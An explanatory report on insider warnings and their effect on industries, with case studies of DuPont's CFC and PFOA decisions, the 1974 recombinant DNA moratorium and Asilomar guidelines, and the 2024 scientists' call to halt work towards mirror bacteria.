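# When insiders' warnings changed how an industry behaved

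## Insider warnings and how to tell whether one worked

In March 1988, managers at the American chemical company DuPont took less than a week to accept their own scientists' advice to wind down production of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), refrigerants that damage the ozone layer (Maxwell and Briscoe 1997, *There's Money in the Air*). Internal papers show that in May 1984, DuPont executives understood that the company's medical and legal departments favoured giving up PFOA, a toxic chemical used to make Teflon, but kept using it (Shapira and Zingales 2026, *Is Pollution Value-Maximizing?*).

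Engineers, scientists and other employees are often the first to see a danger because they run the tests and see the results before outsiders do. Some of their warnings have changed an industry within months, and others have sat in files for decades. The two DuPont decisions are useful to compare because they have so much in common. In both, specialists employed by the company raised a concern with their managers about a chemical it had relied on for decades. Because the same company made both decisions, dividing firms into good and bad explains little here.

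Comparing warnings means settling what counts as one, which is fairly easy, and what counts as a warning having worked, which is not.

### Who counts as an insider

An insider here is someone who works, or until recently worked, in the field or firm whose conduct is in question. An insider warning is an insider's private or public statement that the field's or firm's own work carries a serious risk. This definition excludes some important people, such as the two University of California chemists who proposed in 1974 that CFCs could deplete the ozone layer, because they did not work for the companies that made CFCs. It includes the DuPont scientists who gave the 1988 advice, because DuPont made CFCs.

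The nearest established idea is whistleblowing, which Near and Miceli defined in *Organizational Dissidence* (1985) as "disclosure by organization members (former or current) of illegal, immoral or illegitimate practices" under their employers' control to people or organizations "that may be able to effect action". In *Whistleblowing academic research*, Arroyo and Smaili (2024) reviewed papers published between 1970 and 2022. They report that most academic studies still use this definition, which they consider too narrow by today's standards.

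Near and Miceli's definition includes former employees. It excludes complaining to a friend, unless the friend can do something about the practice. Near and Miceli also specify that whistleblowers lack the authority to stop the practice themselves, so they have to get someone with that authority to act. The complaint can stay inside the organisation. Other scholars disagree and use the word only for people who go outside, but Near and Miceli suggest that a report to anyone may threaten an organisation, since it shows that somebody knows about the practice and wants it to end. Both DuPont warnings went through an internal channel, meaning a route for raising a concern within the organisation, such as a manager, a hotline or the board. If only external disclosure counted (going to a regulator, legislature, court, journalist or the public), neither would be a warning.

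Some people are expected to give warnings as part of their job. Near and Miceli mention auditors and ombudsmen, and DuPont's medical director and the environmental manager of its CFC division were in much the same position. Having such a role gives only limited protection. Near and Miceli cite a US Defense Department auditor who reported a contractor's inflated prices for aircraft parts and then, by his account, had to accept a transfer he did not want. That would be retaliation, which means punishing someone for raising a concern, whether by dismissal, harassment, a lawsuit or less obvious means.

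### Warning an employer and warning a field

The standard definition of whistleblowing fits badly when a scientist warns a whole field. It requires wrongdoing, and Near and Miceli explicitly exclude people who merely suggest improvements to legitimate practices they dislike. A biologist who tells other biologists that a certain kind of experiment might start an epidemic isn't accusing anyone of wrongdoing. The work is legal and may be widely admired, and no single employer controls it. In *Whistleblowing in financial practice*, a review of research on the financial sector, Al-Thani and Wright (2026) report a related criticism that scholars framed the concept around companies and so took an employer and an employee for granted.

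An employee who reports an employer's practice is dealing with a hierarchy in which someone can order the practice stopped and can usually also fire the employee. The evidence tends to be confidential, so much of the dispute is over who gets to see it.

No one person runs a scientific field. A scientist who is worried about a line of research can stop her own experiments, a power that Near and Miceli's whistleblower lacks, but other laboratories can carry on, and a rival may even gain from her restraint. She has to persuade many people, or the few bodies they all depend on, such as funding agencies and journals. Her evidence is mostly public already, and the dispute is over the size of a danger that has not yet hurt anyone. She is unlikely to lose her job for raising the concern, though she may lose some friends.

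Many cases fall between the two. An employee of one AI company may be warning about a race that no single company can end, in which case even a sympathetic boss can provide only part of the remedy.

### Leaving, speaking up and loyalty

The economist Albert Hirschman's *Exit, Voice and Loyalty* (1970) gives the classic account of what members of a declining organisation, or customers of a declining firm, can do. They can leave, which he called exit, or stay and complain in the hope that things improve, which he called voice. Loyalty is the attachment that makes people slow to leave, and so gives voice time to work. Near and Miceli classify whistleblowing as voice.

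Exit and voice interfere with each other. One of Hirschman's starting points was the Nigerian railway, which kept performing badly despite competition from lorries for freight. He argued that the customers with the most reason to complain had already switched to lorries, leaving the railway with those who would tolerate poor service. A firm can lose its critics in the same way when the people most troubled by a product resign. Yet the possibility of exit also strengthens voice, because a manager listens more to someone who might leave and would be hard to replace. Loyalty can also help or hinder voice. It keeps a worried engineer at the firm, with access to the data, but it can also keep him quiet for years.

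Insiders can resign and then explain why in public, which is one reason to count recent leavers as insiders. In a research field, leaving means dropping a line of work, which changes very little if done silently.

Near and Miceli describe the process as four decisions. The observer decides whether the activity is wrong and then whether to report it. The organisation decides whether to halt the activity and whether to punish the person who complained. These last two decisions are separate, though they are often confused. A company can fix a fault and still sack the engineer who reported it, or ignore its doctor's warning while treating her courteously. Retaliation is therefore evidence of how a firm treats dissent, but weak evidence of whether the warning worked.

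### Four steps of response

Scholars disagree on when whistleblowing has been effective. Al-Thani and Wright collect several tests from the literature. The strictest requires the wrongful practice to stop within a reasonable time, at least partly because of the disclosure. A looser one requires only that the organisation open an investigation or change a policy. On a generous reading of the looser test, DuPont's medical director succeeded in 1984. He sent memos to the heads of the business units, and the company called a top-level meeting, heard from its specialists and weighed its options. It then continued production and more than doubled it.

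A single verdict of "worked" or "failed" hides too much, so the cases below use a scale of four steps.

| Step | What has happened | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Acknowledgement | The firm, or leading people in the field, concede on the record that the risk exists | Whether they will do anything |
| Written policy | They commit themselves on paper, in a guideline, a pledge or a moratorium (an agreed temporary halt to a defined kind of work) | Whether anyone keeps to it |
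| Changed conduct | Laboratories or plants actually do something different | Whether it lasts, and whether competitors follow |
| Binding rule | An outside body can enforce the change through a law, a treaty, a permit or a condition of funding | How strictly it does so |

The steps need not come in this order. A rule can take effect before anyone changes their conduct, and conduct can change without a rule. Only changed conduct counts here as a change in practice. A binding rule makes the change more lasting and extends it to people who ignored the warning, which matters most where a single holdout can cause the harm.

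The gap between written policy and changed conduct deserves the most scrutiny because the two can look identical from outside. DuPont's own guideline for PFOA in the surrounding community was one part per billion. Shapira and Zingales report that when the company measured higher levels near its plant, it kept using the chemical and worked on revising the guideline.

The scale measures how an industry responded to a warning, not whether the warning was correct. An industry can reach the top step over a danger that was never serious. People still argue about whether the year 2000 computer bug was such a case, because a successful precaution removes the evidence that it was needed.

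### Would it have happened anyway?

An industry that changes after an insider's warning might have changed anyway, because a regulator was about to act or a better product had come along. No one can observe the counterfactual, which is what would have happened without the warning.

DuPont's 1988 decision on CFCs came within days of the advice, which looks like a clear cause, but in September 1986 the company had already said it would be prudent to limit worldwide CFC emissions and had backed an international agreement to do so. Maxwell and Briscoe conclude that the 1988 decision merely accelerated a two-year-old shift, and that DuPont expected to earn more from substitutes than it did from CFCs. A DuPont official told Congress that nobody discussed the financial effect during the week of the decision. That may well be true, but the company could have done its commercial thinking in 1986.

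However, the two DuPont scientists who gave the advice in 1988 had also run the 1986 assessment that persuaded senior managers to accept limits. Even if the famous week was not decisive, the insiders may have had their influence two years earlier, when the threat of regulation was also growing. The effects of the assessment and the threat are harder to separate, and accounts in which either side claims to have been right all along should not count for much.

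Papers written at the time are better evidence than recollections, because everyone involved later has a reason to present events favorably. A rival firm that faced the same regulators and market but had no insider pressing the point is a useful comparison. If the firm went further or faster than outside pressure required, something else must explain the difference, possibly the warning. The answer will seldom be a plain yes or no, because a warning that only brings an inevitable change forward by five years has still done a lot of good.

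A warning can also be wrongly judged a failure, because it may fail with its first audience and succeed later with another. The papers in which DuPont's staff recorded what they knew about PFOA did not stop the company in 1984. Years later, lawyers obtained such papers through lawsuits and used them as evidence against it. Anyone judging that warning in 1985 would have called it a failure, so it matters to date each step as well as to say whether it happened.

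### The warnings nobody hears about

The other difficulty is selection. The warnings people remember are an unrepresentative sample of those insiders have given, and the selection starts before anyone speaks. Near and Miceli cite a 1981 US Merit Systems Protection Board survey of some 12,000 randomly chosen federal employees, 65% of whom replied. About 80% of respondents put the chance of having an effect among their two most important motives for reporting wrongdoing, and about 40% put protection from retaliation there. If those answers are a fair guide to behaviour, people who expect to be ignored mostly keep quiet, so the record leaves out most of the cases they thought hopeless.

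Most warnings that people voice stay inside the company. Shapira and Zingales could reconstruct the 1984 meeting only because a farming family near the plant, whose cattle had died, sued DuPont and the family's lawyers obtained company files. Until the early 2000s, the neighbours and the relevant regulators knew almost nothing about the chemical. Shapira and Zingales judge that it took a combination of several unlikely events to hold the company to account at all. There is no way to know how many similar meetings took place at companies that nobody sued.

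Finally, fame affects which warnings get written about. Journalists and historians return to warnings that an industry heeded dramatically or that came before a disaster. They have little reason to write about the engineer who predicted a failure that never came, so insiders as a group look more reliable than they probably are. They have just as little reason to write about the manager who read a memo, agreed and promptly had a valve replaced, so internal channels look worse than they probably are. Because the biases don't all point the same way, readers can't correct for them just by being a little more or less pessimistic.

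Shapira and Zingales chose DuPont because its reputation made it an unlikely offender, and they use it to show how the usual restraints can fail together. They make no claim about how common such conduct is. The eight cases in this report have the same limits. They can show how a warning succeeds, but not how likely one is to succeed. They can also rule out a theory that fits only the successes, so they include failures and mixed results. A feature that the successful warnings share doesn't explain their success if the failed ones had it too.

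## Recombinant DNA: biologists halt their own experiments

In July 1974, eleven American scientists asked colleagues everywhere to put off two kinds of genetic experiment, and by all accounts their colleagues did. The eleven were insiders themselves. Two of them, Herbert Boyer and Stanley Cohen, had worked out an easy way to recombine DNA the year before, and a third, David Baltimore, set aside his own polio studies to comply.

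### The technique and the fear

Gene splicing, or recombinant DNA, lets researchers move a gene from one species into the cells of another. *Recombinant DNA Research Guidelines* (1976), from the National Institutes of Health, the US government's medical research agency, explains the steps. Researchers extract DNA from two kinds of cell and add an enzyme that cuts the molecules so that their loose ends fit together. When they mix the pieces, some from one source join with some from the other. One source is often a plasmid, a small ring of DNA that a bacterium carries outside its chromosome and copies separately. The researchers put the altered ring back into a bacterium, which multiplies and passes the foreign gene to its descendants. By 1976 they had put toad and fruit-fly genes into bacteria this way.

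The usual host was *Escherichia coli*, which biologists knew well and could handle easily. But strains of *E. coli* also live in the human intestine, and they can swap genes with other bacteria, including some that cause disease. A gene that a careless laboratory worker swallowed might end up in gut bacteria and spread to other people. Two kinds of gene caused the most worry. Genes from viruses that cause tumours in animals might raise the rate of cancer if gut bacteria carried them. Genes for antibiotic resistance might spread to a dangerous species that doctors could still treat. Nobody had seen either happen, and the NIH officials called the hazards speculative.

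### From one laboratory to the whole field

The first experiment to stop was in the Stanford laboratory of the biochemist Paul Berg, who studied SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in newborn laboratory animals. In the summer of 1971 his graduate student Janet Mertz told a class at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory in New York that she planned to put SV40 genes into *E. coli*. The teacher, the cancer researcher Robert Pollack, insisted that the work stop and contacted Berg.

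Yi (2025), in *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*, uses letters and interviews to reconstruct what followed. Berg saw no real danger at first. Mertz, who had not seriously considered the risk until Pollack raised it, told Berg she would not go on. That winter, after consulting a colleague, Berg suspended the line of work. In 1972 Mertz helped discover a much simpler way of joining DNA and used it to make SV40 hybrids. When someone at a meeting asked whether she had put them into bacteria, which might have made her the first person to clone a gene, she answered that she had sterilised them instead.

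Mertz worried that she might create a dangerous organism, and the field took up that concern. It did not take up her other worry, that the work could lead to the genetic engineering of people, which she thought society, not scientists, should decide about.

In January 1973 Berg helped organise a meeting on laboratory hazards at Asilomar, a conference centre on the California coast. He also had his staff tested for antibodies to SV40. All of them had antibodies, a sign of exposure, though none had reported falling ill.

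Two months later Cohen, at Stanford, and Boyer, at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF), used a single cutting enzyme to join two bacterial plasmids and got *E. coli* to copy the result. Berg later said that this "made it possible for anybody to do anything", according to Distillations' *An Absolute Good?* (2025), a magazine history of the affair. Boyer described the experiment that June at the Gordon Research Conference on Nucleic Acids in New Hampshire, and the participants voted to issue a warning. The two chairs, Singer and Soll (1973), wrote to the president of the National Academy of Sciences that a majority thought some hybrid molecules might be hazardous to laboratory workers and the public. They asked for a committee to study the problem.

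The Academy gave the job to Berg, who was by then getting calls from scientists requesting materials for what he called "some kind of horror experiment". When he asked callers about the risks, he found they had not thought about them. His committee met in April 1974 and published its conclusions that July as *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, usually called the Berg letter.

The signatories asked scientists to defer two types of experiment. The first was making plasmids that could give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or a new ability to produce toxins. The second was joining DNA from animal viruses, including those that cause cancer, to plasmids or other DNA that copies itself. They asked colleagues only to weigh carefully any plan to put other animal DNA into bacteria. They also asked the NIH to set up a committee to write guidelines and called for an international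 meeting early the next year. They conceded that their concern rested on "potential rather than demonstrated risk" and that some worthwhile experiments would have to wait or might never happen.

### Asilomar and the 1976 guidelines

About 150 people came to Asilomar in February 1975, among them 52 scientists from abroad, 16 journalists and 4 lawyers. Baltimore opened the meeting by ruling out two subjects, the genetic engineering of humans and biological weapons. James Watson, the co-discoverer of DNA's structure, had signed the Berg letter but now wanted the halt lifted with or without rules. The argument made no progress until the last evening, when the lawyers explained who might be liable if somebody got hurt. The organisers stayed up writing recommendations, and the next day the participants approved them overwhelmingly, with Watson and Cohen among the few who voted against.

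Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1975), in *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules*, set out the principle that containment should match the estimated risk. They also reported an idea that made this workable: besides sealing the laboratory, biologists could weaken the bacteria so that any that escaped would die. With that safeguard, most experiments could resume. A few could not, such as cloning DNA from highly dangerous germs, cloning toxin genes, and growing more than ten litres of bacteria that made a harmful product.

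The NIH turned these recommendations into guidelines, which took effect on 23 June 1976 for everyone it funded. A scientist who broke them risked losing grants. On the four-step scale, the field had acknowledged the risk in June 1973, adopted a written policy and changed its conduct in July 1974, and accepted a binding rule in June 1976.

The guidelines gave each experiment two grades, one for the room and one for the organism, as described in the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*. For the room, P1 meant ordinary good practice, and P2 added a few precautions. P3 meant keeping the laboratory at lower air pressure than its surroundings, and P4 meant airlocks, protective clothing and a shower on the way out. For the organism, EK1 meant K-12, a laboratory strain of *E. coli* that seldom settles in the human bowel. EK2 meant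 K-12 so weakened that only about one bacterium in 100 million would survive outside the laboratory. EK3 meant an EK2 strain whose weakness researchers had confirmed by feeding it to animals.

Singer (1977), in *A Summary of the National Institutes of Health (USA) Guidelines*, gives the containment grades for each kind of DNA. A biologist looking for one chicken gene might break up all the chicken's DNA and splice the fragments into bacteria at random, in what biologists called a shotgun experiment. Because she cannot know what is among the fragments, she must work at P3 with EK2 bacteria. If she first purifies the gene until it makes up at least 99% of the sample, and has evidence that no harmful genes are present, she may lower one grade by one step, to P2 with EK2 or P3 with EK1. Once she has a colony carrying only the piece she wants, and has shown it to be harmless, she can continue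 at P2 with EK1.

If she had started with human DNA, which might contain viruses able to infect people, she would have needed P4 with EK2 or P3 with EK3. P4 laboratories were scarce, and the second option was unavailable because nobody had submitted an EK3 strain for approval by January 1977.

### Why scientists observed the halt

Nobody enforced the halt of 1974. The fullest study of why it held is *The Asilomar Conference* (2015), which Katja Grace wrote for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from AI, to find lessons for AI safety. She concludes that everyone complied. Part of her evidence is the recollection of Berg, who had reason to remember the halt favorably, but she found no report of a breach.

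The field was small. The Berg letter mentions "several groups" planning such work, and many of them depended on the same few laboratories for materials, including Boyer's, a major source of the cutting enzyme. The signatories included most of the people a young biologist would want to impress. Cohen and Boyer's names mattered especially because they were giving up some uses of their own invention.

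Most of these laboratories also depended on NIH funding. That better explains why they followed the 1976 guidelines than why they observed the halt, because the agency set no penalty for breaking the halt. A biologist about to apply for a grant may still have preferred not to be the one who broke it.

The request was also modest. It covered only two types of experiment and would be reviewed within months. Grace reports that the committee kept the list short partly so that others would accept it. The halt lasted about seven months, after which scientists could resume most of their experiments under containment. Containment was a substitute in the sense relevant to all these cases, because it provided the same benefit with less risk and without burdening the field too heavily.

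Waiting did set researchers back, most of all those who had waited longest. While Berg's group held off on its virus work, Cohen and Boyer kept working with bacterial plasmids. John Morrow, a student in Berg's laboratory, joined them without telling Berg, and by October 1973 the three had cloned frog DNA in bacteria. Berg's group lost its lead, and he was quite upset.

Grace also describes a bias that makes the halt more surprising. Berg, Watson and Maxine Singer, who had co-chaired the Gordon conference, all noticed that scientists tended to think their own experiments safe and other people's risky. Pollack admitted that he would probably have rationalised his fears away if they had threatened his own work. He understood Mertz's experiment but had nothing to lose if she dropped it, which may be the best position for giving a warning.

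Distillations calls the halt a show of allegiance that scientists have not repeated in fifty years. However, biologists have since given up the goal of making mirror bacteria, which are organisms built from mirror-image versions of life's molecules.

### The patent and the first biotechnology company

In 1974 almost nobody was making money from gene splicing, so there was less income to lose by stopping. That began to change during the halt. Niels Reimers, who managed Stanford's technology licensing, read about the frog experiment in the *New York Times* in May and persuaded a hesitant Cohen to seek a patent. Cohen filed an invention disclosure on 24 June, a month before publication of the Berg letter, which he had signed. Stanford applied for the patent in November, three months before Asilomar.

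Yi describes the embarrassment this caused. Morrow and another co-author, Robert Helling, refused to sign away their claims as inventors, and Morrow wrote to Berg about the patent while Berg was preparing the conference. Berg feared that publicity about the patent would derail the discussion of safety, and most participants at Asilomar seem not to have known about it. Critics later accused Cohen of trying to control research. He replied in 1976 that the patent would make the work safer because Stanford would require companies licensing the technique to follow the NIH guidelines. Yi finds little sign that such control worked in the race that followed.

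In April 1976 Boyer and a young venture capitalist, Robert Swanson, founded Genentech to make human insulin in bacteria. The NIH did not fund the company and could not bind it to its guidelines. But under those guidelines, cloning the natural human gene required a P4 laboratory, and Boyer did not want to work in one, so Genentech hired chemists to build the gene from scratch. The guidelines were strict because natural DNA might contain something unknown, whereas a synthetic gene contained only what its makers had put there. Arthur Riggs, one of the chemists, recalled that the controversy "actually influenced a change in the plan". The company had its insulin by September 1978.

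Scientists whom the guidelines did bind committed the best-known breach. Early in 1977, UCSF researchers racing to clone the rat insulin gene used a plasmid that the NIH had not yet certified. They discovered the mistake on 4 February but kept working with the clones, which they eventually destroyed. A writer who spent that period in Boyer's laboratory observed that among its young scientists "it seemed almost chic not to know the NIH rules".

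Companies seem to have behaved better. *The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines* (Johnson 1982), a briefing for the US Congress, reported that most had chosen to comply. Baltimore later told Grace that all of them had followed every recommendation of the NIH's advisory committee. Grace attributes the companies' compliance to social pressure and to their having more money for safety than universities did. Johnson's and Baltimore's claims are hard to check because companies had no duty to report their work. A 1980 Senate bill would have required them to, but it didn't become law.

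### Cambridge and Congress

The scientists had hoped that regulating themselves would keep politicians from intervening. On the day the NIH issued its guidelines, the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, held a hearing on Harvard's plan to build a containment laboratory. The mayor, Al Vellucci, who had long feuded with the university, asked in the press whether this was "the answer to Dr. Frankenstein's dream". Two weeks later the council voted for a three-month moratorium and a review board, whose members included a nun, an engineer and a community activist.

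The board visited laboratories, staged a debate between two Nobel laureates and heard more than 100 hours of testimony. On its advice, Cambridge became the first American city to pass a law on recombinant DNA, which largely adopted the NIH guidelines. The law applied regardless of who funded the research, so it covered work the NIH could not regulate.

Congress considered going further, and by 1978 members had introduced 16 bills, including one from Senator Edward Kennedy for a national licensing commission with a majority of non-scientists. Berg spent much of his time opposing such proposals and wrote to a senator that the whole exercise had become "nightmarish and disastrous" for him. Kennedy eventually dropped his bill, and no federal law passed.

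### How the NIH relaxed the rules

The guidelines began to loosen soon after scientists started working under them. By 1978, Johnson writes, officials had found them unnecessarily restrictive. A revised version took effect that December and required the NIH to publish each proposed further change at least 30 days before its advisory committee debated it in public. The NIH also added 14 members to the committee, six of them not biologists.

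In January 1980 the NIH lowered the requirements for many experiments in K-12, the strain used in about 80% of all studies. It lowered them again that November, and in July 1981 it exempted K-12 work altogether. Baltimore, who had helped start the halt, and his colleague Allan Campbell proposed making the guidelines a voluntary code with no penalties. The committee declined, and in February 1982 it voted 17 to 3 for a looser version that remained mandatory for institutions with NIH funding. Later accounts, including Distillations, say the guidelines became voluntary in 1981, but Johnson, writing at the time, reports the vote.

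The guidelines were loosened partly for scientific reasons. In a 1978 draft update to his letter, Berg counted more than 250 studies with no sign of harm to people or the environment. Biologists had also discovered that animal genes contain interruptions that bacteria cannot remove, so a natural animal gene was unlikely to work in *E. coli*. Yi adds a commercial reason, a political push, growing from the mid-1970s, for deregulation and private ownership of genetic discoveries.

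### Three objections

Watson came to see the moratorium as a mistake, calling it a "silly emotional response" and in 1977 comparing the panic to the rush to build fallout shelters. He was right that the feared organisms never appeared. The 250 studies support him less than they seem to, because researchers did them under containment, but the years of work with little containment after 1981 are strong evidence.

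It is less clear whether the scientists of 1974 should have known. At least one critic, Bernard Davis, argued that spliced bacteria would compete badly in nature, but biologists learned only later that microbes pick up foreign DNA all the time. Grace finds that scientists still disagree, and points out that even a small chance of catastrophe can justify a pause. Berg and colleagues had acknowledged in 1975 that the hazards might prove less serious than they suspected. The pause was short, and the attention to laboratory safety outlasted it. Grace also notes that the weakened *E. coli* turned out tougher than its designers believed, so the precautions would have worked less well than planned if the danger had been real.

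A second complaint is that the organisers kept the agenda too narrow. Ethan Signer, a biologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who had taught Mertz, wanted to discuss eugenics and who would control the research, but the organisers did not invite him. At the meeting, the law professor Alex Capron told the scientists that they were "not competent to judge the risk-benefit ratio of experiments", since that was a decision for society. Yi, writing for the fiftieth anniversary in 2025, also argues that the moratorium did nothing about existing commercial motives and that early pioneers such as Mertz and Morrow lost out. He suggests that without Asilomar, Genentech might not have won the insulin race.

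Berg and Baltimore answered that the meeting succeeded because its agenda was narrow. Scientists could settle what containment each experiment needed, but they could not have settled the ethics of altering human beings in four days. A later attempt to copy Asilomar for stem cells failed, in their view, because that dispute was not about science. Their answer is persuasive about the meeting, but it doesn't address who should have taken up the remaining questions, and for some years nobody with authority did.

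Critics also say that the scientists regulated themselves to stop anyone else from doing it. There is good evidence for this motive. Many participants feared legislation, and the organisers declined to publish one working group's dissent at length alongside the main recommendations. The sociologist Sheldon Krimsky suspects they wanted to avoid an appearance of disagreement that might invite outsiders in. But self-interested rules can still be sound, and Cambridge came close to testing whether these were. Its review board, made up mostly of people with no experiments to protect, studied the question for months and recommended much the same rules.

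## Mirror bacteria: researchers give up their own goal

In December 2024, 38 scientists, some of whom had spent years working towards creating mirror bacteria, wrote in *Science* that nobody should create them. These researchers meant to abandon their work for good unless someone could show that the danger wasn't real, whereas the biologists who agreed to the 1974 moratorium expected to return to their experiments fairly soon. Nobody had made a mirror bacterium, and the scientists thought nobody could for at least a decade.

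### What a mirror bacterium would be

Many molecules come in two forms that mirror each other, as a left hand mirrors a right. Living things use almost entirely left-handed amino acids in their proteins and right-handed units in their DNA. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms. On its own it would function like an ordinary bacterium, but the immune system might fail to deal with it. Immune cells recognise invaders with receptors that fit molecules of the usual handedness. They also cut up an invader's proteins and show the fragments to other immune cells, which helps the body produce antibodies, but the enzymes that do the cutting cannot grip mirror proteins properly. Adamala, Agashe and colleagues (2024), in *Confronting risks of mirror life*, cite experiments in which mirror proteins resisted this cutting and did not reliably provoke antibodies. The viruses and amoebae that keep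 wild bacteria in check might fail in similar ways. The researchers could not rule out that a mirror bacterium would spread like an invasive species and cause fatal infections in many animals and plants, including people.

### How the researchers changed their minds

As early as 1992, after a team made the first mirror-image protein, other chemists warned that mirror organisms "would have built-in immunity to attack from normal life", Ireland (2026) recalls in *Danger in the mirror*. Synthetic biologists, who design and build living systems, paid little attention. David Relman, a microbiologist at Stanford, says the argument then seemed almost purely theoretical.

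*No one's sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all* (Ornes, 2026) draws on interviews to describe what happened next. In February 2019, about 30 synthetic biologists and ethicists met in Virginia to suggest ambitious ideas for the US National Science Foundation (NSF) to fund, and they settled on mirror bacteria. John Glass of the J. Craig Venter Institute, a pioneer of synthetic cells, remembers that everybody thought the idea was cool. Making them might reveal something about how cells work or how life began, and mirror microbes might one day manufacture drugs. That year the NSF awarded $4 million for work towards mirror cells, and Kate Adamala, a synthetic biologist at the University of Minnesota, received part of the money. Chinese and European agencies funded related projects.

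Glass later noticed that the 2019 meeting had included no immunologist or infectious disease specialist. The concern came from outside the meeting. Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker now called Coefficient Giving, had been studying catastrophic biological risks since about 2016. In 2019 it began funding Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), to investigate several such risks, including mirror life. He grew more worried as he read. Over dinner near Washington in February 2022, he took Relman through his argument, hoping Relman would find a mistake. Relman found none, and neither did the ecologists, microbiologists and immunologists he consulted afterwards.

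From late 2023, a growing group asked experts to disprove the claim that mirror cells would be an existential threat. Timothy Hand, an immunologist at the University of Pittsburgh, at first saw little to worry about, since the body can make antibodies against any shape. He became alarmed when he looked at the earlier stages of the immune response, because a body that does not detect an infection may never start making antibodies. Glass says he began to feel ill as Relman and a scientist from Open Philanthropy went through the arguments with him. Adamala had already dropped her own work towards a mirror cell in 2023, according to The Express Tribune's *'Mirror bacteria' synthesis could pose threat to humanity, experts warn*. She told Ornes she was embarrassed that she hadn't raised the risks herself.

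Robert Pollack had no stake in the tumour-virus experiment he challenged in 1971, and Esvelt had none in mirror cells. In both cases the people who did have a stake then took up the warning, which made it much harder to dismiss.

Asking experts to refute a claim tests it better than asking them to endorse it. But experts who stayed unconvinced had no reason to sign the paper, so the agreement of its 38 authors is a poor guide to how many biologists would agree.

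### What the 38 authors asked for

The researchers published the *Science* article alongside a 299-page technical report. They recommended that research aimed at creating mirror bacteria not be permitted, and that funders state they would not support it. They also wanted steps to prevent anyone from producing a complete mirror genome or a complete set of mirror proteins, and asked governments to consider passing new laws and monitoring certain purchases. Chemists could still make individual mirror molecules for research and medicine, and most work on ordinary synthetic cells would continue.

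The researchers rejected the compromise that had let gene splicing resume in 1975, which was to use weakened bacteria. Mirror bacteria might evolve to escape such safeguards, or people might make mistakes. Once a safe version existed, someone else could also make one without the safeguards.

Journalists were unsure whether to call the request a halt, which lasts as long as researchers keep agreeing to it, or a ban, which someone must enforce. Axios corrected its story to say that the scientists wanted a halt, not a ban, but some of the signatories wrote in The Scientist's *Mirror Bacteria Research Poses Significant Risks, Dozens of Scientists Warn* that calling for a ban was not something they did "often or lightly".

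### Pledges, advice and rules

Researchers changed their conduct before anyone wrote a policy. In 2025 two of the authors reported in Think Global Health, an online magazine, that to the best of their knowledge all research aimed at creating mirror bacteria had stopped. In July 2026 *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'*, in BBC Science Focus, reported that no group was known to be working on it. Both reports rely on what a small research community knows about itself, and its members would probably hear of a grant-funded project but not of a secret one. Better evidence of restraint is that people such as Adamala dropped work they had already begun. The absence of mirror bacteria is not evidence of restraint, since nobody could have built one by 2026.

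After a meeting at Asilomar in February 2025, fifty years after the original conference there, nearly 100 researchers, funders and policymakers signed a statement that nobody should create mirror life until research "convincingly demonstrates" that the risks would not be severe. The statement puts the burden of proof on anyone who wants to create it, but signatories face no penalty for changing their minds.

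Several American funders have also committed not to support this work. The Alfred P. Sloan Foundation announced that it would not finance research leading to a mirror microorganism, and Renaissance Philanthropy published *Why We Won't Fund Research Towards the Creation of Mirror Organisms* in November 2025. Ireland reports that some funders have told the synthetic biologists they support to avoid enabling mirror life. Such an instruction comes closest to a rule, since a funder can withhold money, but it applies only to people who take that funder's grants. UKRI, Britain's public research funder, has only added mirror biology to its guidance on research that someone might misuse.

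UNESCO's International Bioethics Committee has recommended a precautionary global moratorium, and in March 2026 the UN Secretary-General's Scientific Advisory Board, in *Mirror Life*, argued for measures such as a global forum to agree on "red lines". Neither body can bind a government or a laboratory. The British government has promised to work towards identifying and reducing the risks, according to GCBR Organization Updates (2026), a newsletter on biological threats. But RAND, an American research organisation, observes in *Principles for Communicating the Risks of Mirror Life* that governments have yet to set out actual policies. The major scientific bodies have not declared a moratorium either. Paul-Enguerrand Fady of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British policy institute, told Ireland that he was disappointed, because he thought a promise not to do research that leads directly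 to mirror life was a simple thing to ask.

The US National Academies, which advise the American government on science, held a two-day workshop in September 2025. *Mirror Image Biology* (2026), the record of the meeting, lists points made by individual speakers and does not present them as a consensus. One speaker said that significant evidence for assessing the threat was lacking, and another thought it premature to identify measures to reduce the risk.

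The Academies held the workshop at the request of the Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund, a nonprofit that researchers behind the *Science* article helped found. Coefficient Giving, which had paid for Esvelt's early research, is one of the fund's backers. So a good part of the discussion traces back to one donor's concern. That doesn't make the concern mistaken, but the meetings don't independently confirm it.

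On the four-step scale, the field had acknowledged the risk, changed its conduct and put commitments in writing by late 2026. It had no binding rule beyond the terms of some grants.

### Why stopping cost so little

No product or revenue depended on mirror bacteria. The Venter Institute, where Glass works, describes interest in them as "currently academic" in *Risks of mirror bacteria*. It adds that chemists can already make the mirror proteins and nucleic acids that medicine might need, so a substitute existed before anyone asked for the halt. Adamala and her colleagues gave up an exciting problem and a share of some grants, but they kept their laboratories and most of their methods. They also did not have to watch a rival overtake them, as Paul Berg did while he held back his virus work in the 1970s, because no rival is known to have carried on.

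The researchers were giving up little, so little outside pressure was needed, and they faced little. Nobody had been harmed, so there was no one to sue, and no regulator was threatening to act. The authors briefed officials in advance at the White House, the NIH, the NSF, the United Nations, and the British and Singaporean governments. Glass says they were trying not to take anyone by surprise.

### The case for waiting

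In *Should research on mirror-image molecular biology be stopped?* (2025), Ting Zhu, a molecular biologist at Westlake University in China, makes the fullest case against a broad halt. He considers mirror organisms "well beyond the reach of present-day science". His own group needed nearly four years to make one mirror protein fragment of about 470 amino acids, and he argues that a living cell is orders of magnitude more complex than anything chemists can synthesise.

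Mirror peptides and nucleic acids last longer in the body than natural ones and can provoke a much milder immune response. Dozens are already in development as possible drugs for cancer, metabolic diseases, infections and inflammatory disorders. Zhu fears that restrictions aimed at mirror bacteria, which are still a distant prospect, would also apply to this work. He adds that if such a remote possibility justified a moratorium on basic research, the same reasoning would justify precautionary rules across much of biotechnology, physics and computer science. He compares such a moratorium to banning molecular cloning long before anyone had used it to make insulin.

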